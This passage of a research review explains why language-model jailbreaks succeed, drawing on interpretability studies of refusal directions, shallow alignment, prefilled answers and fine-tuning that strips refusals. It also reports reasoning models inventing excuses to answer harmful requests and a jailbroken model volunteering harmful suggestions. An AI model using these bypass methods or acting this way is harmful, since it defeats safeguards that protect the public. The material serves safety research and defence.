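Suppose a prompt can be changed in only two ways, and only the first affects its meaning. If a small step in the first raises the model's tendency to answer by 3 units and an equal step in the second raises it by 4, then the gradient is g = (3, 4), and the part of it unrelated to meaning is R = (0, 4). An ideal model would have g = (3, 0), so R would be (0, 0) and an attacker would have nothing to exploit.

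Chen and colleagues then ask what it would take to remove every such escape direction around harmful prompts. Their argument relies on the fact that a very smooth function's exact values in one small region determine its values throughout the connected region around it. Removing the escape directions completely near harmful prompts would therefore also fix how the same parts of the model behave on nearby harmless prompts. If useful answers to those prompts require different behaviour, safety trades off against usefulness, because no setting of the parameters can both remove every escape direction and produce those answers.

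The trade-off depends on harmful and harmless prompts making different demands on the model, which Chen and colleagues consider likely but do not prove for every real model. They analyse complete removal of the directions, but accept that weakening them may be enough in practice. Their mathematics also describes very small changes to a prompt's numerical representation. An attacker can only type words, and there may be no wording that produces the required change.

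Chen and colleagues tested five open-weight models against five attack methods, using 100 pairs of prompts for each combination. Each pair consisted of a refused request and a jailbreak that worked. Nearly all of the shift from refusing to answering lay along escape directions. This is weaker support than it seems, because they assumed as a baseline that a plain harmful prompt has no escape directions, and their method then counts almost any effect of added words as an escape. They have yet to compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones or with harmless rewordings. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity are a more direct way to find causes.

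### Can developers train the gaps away?

None of these results shows that a particular gap must stay open. The proofs concern perfect safety, but a developer may be satisfied with making attacks too slow or unreliable to be worth the trouble. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning also changed the quantity that earlier work had suggested was fixed. A developer who knows that models treat a disguised request differently from a plain one can train against that difference.

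This is the aim of consistency training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and receives the plain harmful request, which it refuses. The other, the student, receives the same request inside a jailbreak and writes an answer. For each token of that answer, the method compares the probability the student gave it with the probability the teacher would have given it after the plain request:

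δ = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a word that begins a harmful answer and the teacher assigns it 0.6 per cent, δ is log 100, or about 4.6, and training makes the word less likely. If the two agree, δ is zero and training makes no correction. In an older form of consistency training, the student imitates refusals that the teacher wrote in advance. Han and colleagues argue that this encourages the student to memorise the wording of the training prompts, whereas training on its own answers carries over better to new attacks.

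Researchers trained three small open-weight models on 100 requests from HarmBench, each paired with a jailbreak, and tested them on 100 others. Before training, jailbreaks written in advance succeeded on 32 to 38 per cent of the test requests. After training, these jailbreaks succeeded on at most 1 per cent with the new method and at most 4 per cent with the old one.

In a harder test, Han and colleagues used an attacker that could adapt. They trained another language model by reinforcement learning to break each version of each target, using 15 requests for practice, then gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded and each model's score on a set of mathematics problems. The attack figures come from the paper's detailed results because its abstract and main text are inconsistent about the older method.

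| Model | Training | Requests broken by the adaptive attacker | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None added | 95% | 89% |
| | Older method | 17% | 88% |
| | New method | 0% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 100% | 81% |
| | Older method | 12% | 57% |
| | New method | 1% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None added | 94% | 91% |
| | Older method | 0% | 7% |
| | New method | 0% | 88% |

Successful attacks fell by a very large amount, which no attack family in the theories above would have led one to expect from 100 training pairs. But the training weakened the models' other abilities more than the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 22 points in mathematics and 19 on a test of graduate-level science. All three models scored 8 to 16 points lower on following detailed instructions, as one would expect if refusing and obeying compete. The older method's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b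 means little, because the model could barely do anything else afterwards.

The method can only extend refusals that a model already makes. If the teacher answers the plain request, the student has no refusal to copy. The method also treats the plain and disguised requests as equivalent, which is sometimes debatable. One of Han and colleagues' examples pairs a request for a fraudster's script with one for a film scene about the same fraud, and a screenwriter might reasonably object to getting the same refusal.

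Han and colleagues' prepared jailbreaks all used role play or invented scenarios, and their adaptive attacker started from similar examples. The prepared attacks included no ciphers or machine-searched text, and the researchers report no tests with long runs of examples or escalating conversations. Their attacker was a small model, so the results don't show how long the defence would hold against a skilled person. Wei and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to test other kinds of attack. In 2023, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Other attacks still got it to answer all 32 harmful requests.

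## Experiments inside the model on how refusal works and fails

Wei and colleagues could not see inside GPT-4 or Claude, so they had to use prompts and answers to infer why jailbreaks work. With an open-weight model, researchers can record the calculations behind a refusal, change some of them and check whether the model still refuses.

### The refusal direction

A chat model processes text in a few dozen stages called layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers called activations for each token, about 4,000 per token in a model with eight billion parameters. At first, a token's activations represent little more than the token itself, but each layer adds information from the preceding text. The last token's activations at the final layer determine the probabilities of the next token.

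A direction is a fixed pattern of change across that list, such as raising the first number a lot, lowering the second a little and leaving the third unchanged. Many concepts, including sentiment and the language of a text, seem to have their own directions. The further a token's activations lie along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a small set of harmful requests and a small set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted:

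r = (mean activations on harmful requests) − (mean activations on harmless requests)

If activations were only two numbers long, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), then r would be (4, 0). Its second number is 0 because both averages have the same second number. A new request with activations (4, 7) would have a large component along r, and its second number would not affect that component.

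A difference in averages shows only that something distinguishes the two sets, so the researchers also intervened. When they suppressed the direction while the model was running, it answered harmful requests it normally refused, and when they strengthened the direction, it refused harmless ones. Suppressing it did little harm to scores on most tests of general ability, although Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that truthfulness scores fell.

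These tests showed that the direction can control refusal, which also made it possible to remove refusals from downloaded models. Jailbreaks may work differently, because there may be many ways to stop a refusal. There is some evidence that machine-searched text works through the direction, since Arditi and colleagues found that such text weakened activation along the direction. Other types of attack were less uniform.

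### More than one direction

Averaging can produce only one direction for each pair of prompt sets. Wollschläger and colleagues instead had a program search for directions that made refusals steadily more likely when strengthened and, when suppressed, stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless requests. They applied the method to Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

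The search found several directions that met the conditions, as well as whole regions of such directions between them, which the researchers call cones. If two directions define a cone, any mixture of them in positive amounts also controls refusal. The search found cones defined by as many as five directions.

Directions at right angles to each other can still interact, because later layers combine what earlier layers kept apart. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also required that suppressing one direction not change how strongly the other is active in any layer. Some pairs also passed this stricter test, which is good evidence against a single direction controlling refusal. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses all of these directions, since the program searched for any direction that could control refusal.

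A second challenge came from comparing different reasons for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, crime, questions too vague to answer and tasks the model cannot perform. They used three models with seven to nine billion parameters and at least 32 prompts of each kind. They compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6.

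Joad and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign that the directions are distinct, but random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so 0.5 is also a substantial overlap. Some of that overlap may come from the method, since most of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts and the researchers therefore subtracted much the same average each time.

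When the researchers strengthened each direction and tested it on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, every direction raised refusals of both kinds of prompt at nearly the same rate. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification. Suppressing a direction was more selective. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still declined 30 to 50 per cent of vague or impossible requests.

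The suppression result seems more informative, because a strong push towards any sort of refusal may be enough to make a model refuse. The single direction from 2024 remains a useful approximation for harmful requests, but it does not cover everything a model does when it declines.

### Registering harm without refusing

It was also unclear what the 2024 direction measured. Models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harm from refusal by measuring one direction at the last token of the user's request and comparing it with the refusal direction. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction slightly later, at the standard tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

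To test whether the earlier direction represented harm, Zhao and colleagues used a question that reversed the usual replies, so that the model had to accept if a request was harmful and decline if it was harmless. Strengthening the harm direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model classified the request as harmful. In a forum post about the study, they add that a model may internally classify a request as harmless and still refuse it, which could explain some over-refusal.

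If the two are separate, a jailbreak could weaken either one. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured both directions with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then compared three kinds of successful jailbreak. The table shows how each kind registered in Llama before and during its answer.

| Attack | Harm in the prompt | Refusal before answering | Harm while answering |
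|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Registered | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A persona left the request recognisably harmful but stopped the refusal, while code made the request look much like a harmless one. This fits the idea that role play and disguise exploit different weaknesses. The reworded requests are harder to explain, because the model complied with them even though the refusal direction was active. Chua and colleagues say in their summary that successful attacks suppress this direction, but something else must also affect whether the model complies.

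Their other main finding is that harm registered during the answer even when it had not in the prompt. They conclude that the model recognises what it is writing. "Recognises" may be too strong, because they defined the later harm direction as the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and anything that distinguishes harmful text, including its vocabulary, would contribute to that difference. A LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, warns that directions can pick up such superficial cues and then fail on new data. It also found that different kinds of harm have related directions rather than a single shared one.

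Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that harmful requests would activate both directions together, in the prompt and in the answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of about 4.7 in each model. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the drop alone doesn't show that linking the directions was responsible.

Models can also still recognize harm after more drastic changes. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found that models altered in three ways complied with harmful requests about equally but differed internally, and some still correctly classified the requests as harmful.

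### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusal can also fail because of where in the answer it takes effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models they were trained from. They gave each pair of models 330 harmful requests with prepared harmful answers, and measured how far the chat model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's at each position in the answer.

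The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the chat model's probability for a token, q is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 90 per cent and the base model gives it 10 per cent, D = 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. If both models give the same probabilities, D is 0.

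The chat model's predictions diverged strongly from the base model's for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment.

Shallow alignment can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its opening. Suppose a base model has a 50 per cent chance of opening with agreement and an 80 per cent chance of completing a harmful answer after that opening. The chance of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. Training that cuts the first probability to 0.1 per cent and leaves the second unchanged reduces the total to 0.08 per cent. But if an attacker supplies the opening, the model still has an 80 per cent chance of completing the harmful answer.

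Starting an answer with a refusal can also make a model without safety training less harmful. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with a few words of refusal, the figure fell to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the words. The model had learned in pretraining that a text that begins by declining usually goes on to decline. Safety training therefore needs to change only the opening of an answer to make a model look safe.

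*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training produces this shortcut. In standard training on example answers, the correction for each token is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the right token. A base model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of only 5 per cent, so 1 − p is 0.95. Once the refusal has begun, it might give each of the next words 99 per cent, so 1 − p is only 0.01 and nearly all the learning happens at the start.

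People writing training answers also rarely begin with a harmful response and then switch to a refusal, so Qi and colleagues made such examples themselves. They trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 harmful requests, and in half the cases they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

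| Attack and test list | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied generation settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied generation settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model lost little general quality. Graders preferred its answers to those of an older model 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent. The largest gains were mostly against supplied openings, which closely resemble the new training examples. GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, so shallow alignment explains part of its success but probably not all.

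Later methods move the safety decision away from the first word. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The effect of safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a high divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and the answer, with little change on ordinary tasks. A high divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, but attacks are needed to test whether the change makes the model safer.

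### The pull of text already begun

Two 2026 studies examined what happens inside a model when it continues a harmful text instead of refusing. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B with an attack that relies on a model's tendency to continue text.

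For each head, they ran the model on a version of the prompt that it refused, but inserted that head's activations from the version that succeeded. If this changed the next-token probabilities, the head helped explain the difference between the two outcomes. Only a few heads mattered, mostly in the middle and late layers. The researchers then switched off these heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

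Making the heads stronger had the expected effects on Llama 2. On one list of requests, the attack normally succeeded 16 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 4 per cent with three safety heads at five times their usual strength, and rose to 64 per cent with three continuation heads at that strength. On a second list, the rate was normally 58 per cent. It fell to 16 per cent with the stronger safety heads and rose to 92 per cent with the stronger continuation heads.

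This is direct evidence that parts of the model work against each other, as the theory of competing objectives suggests. The names given to these parts are a bit more specific than the tests support. A "continuation head" is one that favours this attack, and it may do other things besides continuing text. The answers were also limited to 32 tokens, which is enough to show whether the model had begun to comply but not whether it would have given a full harmful answer.

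Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied the simpler case in which the model is given the opening of its answer. On 100 harmful requests, a supplied opening cut the refusal rate of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 100 to 3 per cent. The rate fell from 98 to 24 per cent on a model with 7 billion parameters and from 100 to 15 per cent on one with 14 billion, so the weakness isn't confined to very small models.

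Kwon also trained a probe, a simple program that estimates from the model's activations whether a request is harmful. Its scores averaged 0.975 out of 1 for the harmful requests that the small model answered, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The attack could not have changed these scores, because the model processes the prompt before it reaches the supplied opening. As Kwon acknowledges, the test shows only that a strong internal signal of harm was not enough to cause a refusal.

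The signal still had some influence. With a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The sample is small, but neither the length of the prompt nor the number of alarming words predicted whether the model refused.

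To find where refusal failed, Kwon strengthened the harm direction at different points in the answer's supplied opening and the next 18 tokens. Strengthening it in the first half of this span brought refusals back to 42 per cent, about the same as strengthening it throughout. In the second half, it brought them back to only 6 per cent, even at double strength. Strengthening it at the first token alone gave 9 per cent. The critical part was therefore early, as Qi and colleagues had found, but longer than one token.

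Kwon's controls also show how an intervention can mislead. Replacing the activations at the start of the answer with the average from harmful requests brought refusals back to 100 per cent, but so did replacing them with the average from harmless requests. The first result therefore doesn't establish that the missing harm signal was the cause. Any large disturbance at that point stopped the model from continuing the supplied text, after which it refused. Strengthening only the harm direction produced more refusals than strengthening random ones (48 against 14 per cent in one comparison), but the random directions varied from 0 to 60 per cent.

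Another control by Kwon affects how to interpret Deng and colleagues' competition. When Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from drawing on the supplied opening, the chat model refused more often. In a base model, which had no safety training, the same step reduced harmful continuations from 64 to 25 per cent, while a comparable disturbance elsewhere left them at 64 per cent. The opening seems to work mainly by giving the model a text to continue, rather than by disabling a special safety mechanism. Kwon found signs of a small additional effect from safety training but could not fully separate the two effects.

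### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Most of these studies look for a single explanation of many jailbreaks, and their findings conflict. Some researchers found that jailbreaks make the model represent a request as less harmful. Another team found that in 90 per cent of successful jailbreaks the model still represented the request as harmful. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) review this work in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* and suggest that the explanation may depend on the attack and on the subject of the request. They therefore look for the smallest set of internal changes that would have made a particular jailbreak fail.

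One method starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. The method then estimates which feature, at which token of the jailbreak, would bring the model's first word closest to a refusal if its value were replaced with the one from the refused request. It makes that replacement, recalculates and looks for the next.

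Kumar and Ahuja tested this on 50 jailbreaks and four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On a Llama model, about six changes on average were enough to restore a refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. In the early layers, the most important changes were at the tokens of the request. In later layers, they were almost all at punctuation and the standard tokens that follow the request, which suggests that the model forms its assessment at those tokens before answering.

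Six changes out of many thousands of possible ones is a compact explanation, and much more specific than "the refusal direction was weak". It explains how to undo a jailbreak, but may not fully explain how the jailbreak worked. Other sets of six changes might also have undone it, and the jailbreak may have altered many features that the method didn't need to restore. The method also predicts a refusal from the first word of the answer. This works well because alignment is shallow, but it would work less well on a model trained to refuse partway through an answer.

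### Why some jailbreaks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when a jailbreak made for one model also works on another, as GCG's sometimes did. They applied 33 kinds of attack to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. They used the average of the ten scores as a jailbreak's strength against a model, and the highest score to decide whether it had succeeded.

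They also measured how similarly two models represent text, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations were closest to it in each model, then calculated

similarity = (neighbours in both models) / (neighbours in either model)

If 60 of a prompt's neighbours are the same in both models, the two models have 140 distinct neighbours between them, and the similarity for that prompt is 60/140, or 0.43. The study combines the counts for all the prompts. The measure uses no harmful requests, so it doesn't just reflect two models refusing the same things.

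Across 380 pairs of models, counting each direction separately, a jailbreak's strength against one model better predicted its success against the other when the two had similar representations. Transfer was never weak between models with high similarity, but it varied between models with low similarity and was sometimes strong. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

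The researchers then made some models more similar by training one on another's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks transferred better between them afterwards. This is evidence that the original pattern was not a coincidence. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. The result seems compatible with both explanations, because two models that represent a disguised request in the same way may also generalise their refusal training in the same way, leaving the same gap. Models from the same developer are also likely to share training data as well as representations.

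The study implies that keeping a closed model's parameters secret gives limited protection if a similar open-weight model exists, but it measured similarity only among open-weight models.

### Reasoning models that talk themselves out of refusing

Some models stop refusing after further training, without any attack. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open-weight chat models that developers had trained further to reason about mathematics, science or code. The models came from several families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before this training, they gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 60 to 95 per cent. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5, with a threshold of 2 for harmful, so these figures include some fairly mild answers.

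In many cases the written reasoning contained an excuse for complying. When one model was asked about stealing credit card details from a shop, its reasoning described the user as a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. Other models treated a question as hypothetical or meant for fiction. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the excuses resemble the stories that attackers tell. The user asks plainly, however, so it is not a jailbreak in the usual sense.

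The models could still identify harm. When Yong and Bach asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly classified 95 to 99 per cent as unsafe. In more than 85 per cent of self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning contained an acknowledgement that the request was harmful or illegal, followed by a justification for answering it.

The researchers tracked two internal directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm, as a seven-billion-parameter model reasoned. Training on reasoning problems had already moved the model strongly towards compliance before it wrote a word. In one example traced sentence by sentence, perceived harm then fell and compliance rose as excuses accumulated in its reasoning. Strengthening the harm direction just after an excuse could bring back a refusal, so the model was not yet committed to answering.

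Self-jailbreaking accounts for only part of the problem, since 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model, followed reasoning that contained an excuse. The general shift towards compliance may be the main cause, and the excuses may be partly a result of it. But they seem to have some effect of their own, since Yong and Bach found that the excuses could also get other models to comply.

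Adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data produced a model that refused over 95 per cent of the harmful requests and kept its performance on reasoning problems. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models on this kind of reasoning at a much larger scale, so the high rates that Yong and Bach measured are a poor guide to commercial reasoning models. They are more relevant to anyone who takes a safety-trained open-weight model and improves its mathematics without retesting its refusals.

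## Tests on models whose weights anyone can download

Yong and Bach found that training a model on mathematics can accidentally weaken its refusals. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also weaken its refusals on purpose. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), finds that basic techniques remove refusal training cheaply. Users can also run the model without filters, and the developer cannot patch downloaded copies.

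Refusal training is easy to undo partly because it changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. In 2023, Qi and colleagues retrained aligned models from Meta and OpenAI on small sets of harmful examples, and the models lost most of their refusals. Harmless training data weakened the refusals too, though less. The problem isn't confined to open weights, since the researchers retrained OpenAI's closed model through the company's own fine-tuning service. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the data customers upload and refuse service to those customers.

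An altered model may also be more useful to an attacker than a jailbroken one, because the attacker can remove its refusals without the loss of accuracy that many jailbreak prompts cause. A test that uses only prompts therefore gives a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model.

### How long an attack takes

UK AISI timed how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak that would draw out forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones. But they broke some closed models about as fast as the open-weight ones, either because the providers had weaker defences or because the requests covered a subject the provider had defended less well. UK AISI doesn't specify whether its experts altered the open-weight models or only prompted them, or whether any filters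 were running.

These results suggest that releasing a model's weights limits how well its developer can protect it, while a closed model's protection depends on how much work its provider puts in. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, including closed ones.

### DeepSeek and GLM

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models. CAISI attacked the models with prompts. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, it ran downloaded copies instead of using DeepSeek's service, so any filters on that service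 did not affect the results.

The gap is too large to be an accident of scoring, and it agrees with the high success rates that Chu's and Hagendorff's teams found for DeepSeek-V3. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from refusal training, because two of the US models in the evaluation, GPT-5 and Opus 4, are closed, and their providers' filters may have stopped some attacks. Another US model, gpt-oss, is open-weight, so the evaluation was not simply a comparison of open models with closed ones.

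CAISI described its set-up more fully the following summer in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is another Chinese company, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the refusal training intact and no added filters, as a user who downloaded it might. It tested the US models with their public filters switched on. This is a fair comparison of what users would meet in practice, but it cannot separate the quality of the refusal training from the effect of the filters.

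CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective. Even with the jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, much as attacks confused the small models in Hong and colleagues' experiments. In a separate test, CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws, with up to 300 messages for each, and the model never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the wording is not openly malicious.

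This may explain an apparent conflict with reports from hackers. Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen users of Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak for hacking. Someone who describes an attack as a technical exercise may credit a jailbreak prompt for help the model would have given without it.

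On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so the result is weak evidence of how much the model would help someone cause harm.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

In July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. The institutes gave it these tasks directly and describe no jailbreak or alteration of the model. They published the results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and do not specify whether any of the company's filters were on.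 They had switched off the filters on the US models used for comparison to measure those models' full abilities, so the test compares ability and cannot rank the companies' safeguards.

Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Compliance with a harmful request is more dangerous when the model is able to carry it out, but the refusal rates in most jailbreak studies don't measure that ability.

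Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used prompts to attack Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm in the same month. Both gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. The BBC reported the findings in September, and bdnews24.com summarised its story in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that once jailbroken, Kimi produced unprompted suggestions on other harmful subjects and became "inventive and creative". This suggests the attack did more than extract one answer, but the summary contains no success rate or expert view on whether the advice would work.

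Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on Kimi's computing infrastructure. This suggests that at least some of the testing was done on a hosted service rather than a downloaded copy. The summary doesn't specify which filters, if any, were active, but if Moonshot's own protections were on, they failed to stop the attack.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, and published its findings on September 12. Mindgard says Moonshot replied only after the BBC asked for comment. Moonshot has since begun an internal review and told the BBC it welcomes outside scrutiny. It told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That could be consistent with Mindgard's findings if the internal tests used plain requests, without a jailbreak.

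### Removing the knowledge

If anyone can undo a model's refusals, a developer might do better to publish a model that lacks the harmful knowledge. To test this in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text relevant to biological threats removed. They used a list of terms to find suspect documents, then a classifier to examine those more closely. The screening took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

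The filtered models did much worse on the removed subject and about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Protections added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. This makes sense because an attacker who undoes a refusal only has to expose information the model already contains, while an attacker with a filtered model has to teach it the subject.

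The filtered models could still use dangerous material that a user or a search tool put in the prompt, because they kept the general ability to read and reason. Filtering still removes some uplift, since someone who already has the right documents needs the model less. But a model connected to a search engine may find the documents for its user.

It is also uncertain how well filtering would work on much larger models, which might infer some of the missing information from ordinary biology. UK AISI calls the evidence for filtering early and says it remains unclear how precisely filtering can remove harmful abilities. Biologists with a good reason to ask would lose access to the information too. Filtering is better at preventing harmful instructions than incitement. A model can't give a correct recipe without the facts, but it could probably write a call to violence using a general command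 of language and a sentence or two about the target.

### Training against retraining

Another approach keeps the knowledge but tries to make the safeguards survive retraining. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method of this kind in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, they repeatedly simulate an attacker who retrains the model, then adjust the original parameters so that the simulated attack achieves less. In simplified form, the training minimises

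loss = (harmful ability after simulated retraining) + λ × (error on ordinary tasks)

where λ sets how much weight ordinary usefulness gets. Suppose two versions of a model are equally safe before an attack, but the same retraining restores 80 per cent of the first one's harmful ability and 20 per cent of the second's. Ordinary safety training would not distinguish them, while this method favours the second unless it is too much worse at harmless work.

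Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to how the retraining was run defeated protections that had looked durable in the original tests. The developer can simulate only some attacks in advance, and an attacker with the weights can keep trying others in private. UK AISI also found limited progress in protecting open-weight models, even in exploratory academic work.

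### The case for publishing weights

Much of what researchers know about why refusals fail comes from experiments that needed access to a model's parameters. Because a developer can't patch a model once it is released, an outside team can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, while a provider may change or withdraw a closed one. UK AISI lists wider independent scrutiny among the benefits of openness, along with innovation and competition.

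Privacy is a practical reason to run a downloaded model. A hospital or law firm that uses one on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential text to a provider, which might store it to look for misuse. But then nobody outside can see misuse either. Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, want more effort put into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI, but when a model runs on a private computer, no provider has records for investigators to request.

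The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the US economy because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best models. The committee regards their spread as a deliberate Chinese strategy and a growing security risk. Even so, in its first set of recommendations it proposes building an American alternative, because US companies offer no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

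Supporters of open weights also point out that closed models fail. Wei (2026) argues in the South China Morning Post article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models are not inherently safer. Wei cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The attack gives good reason to doubt that closed developers always control their systems, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks because no outside user had talked the agents out of a refusal.

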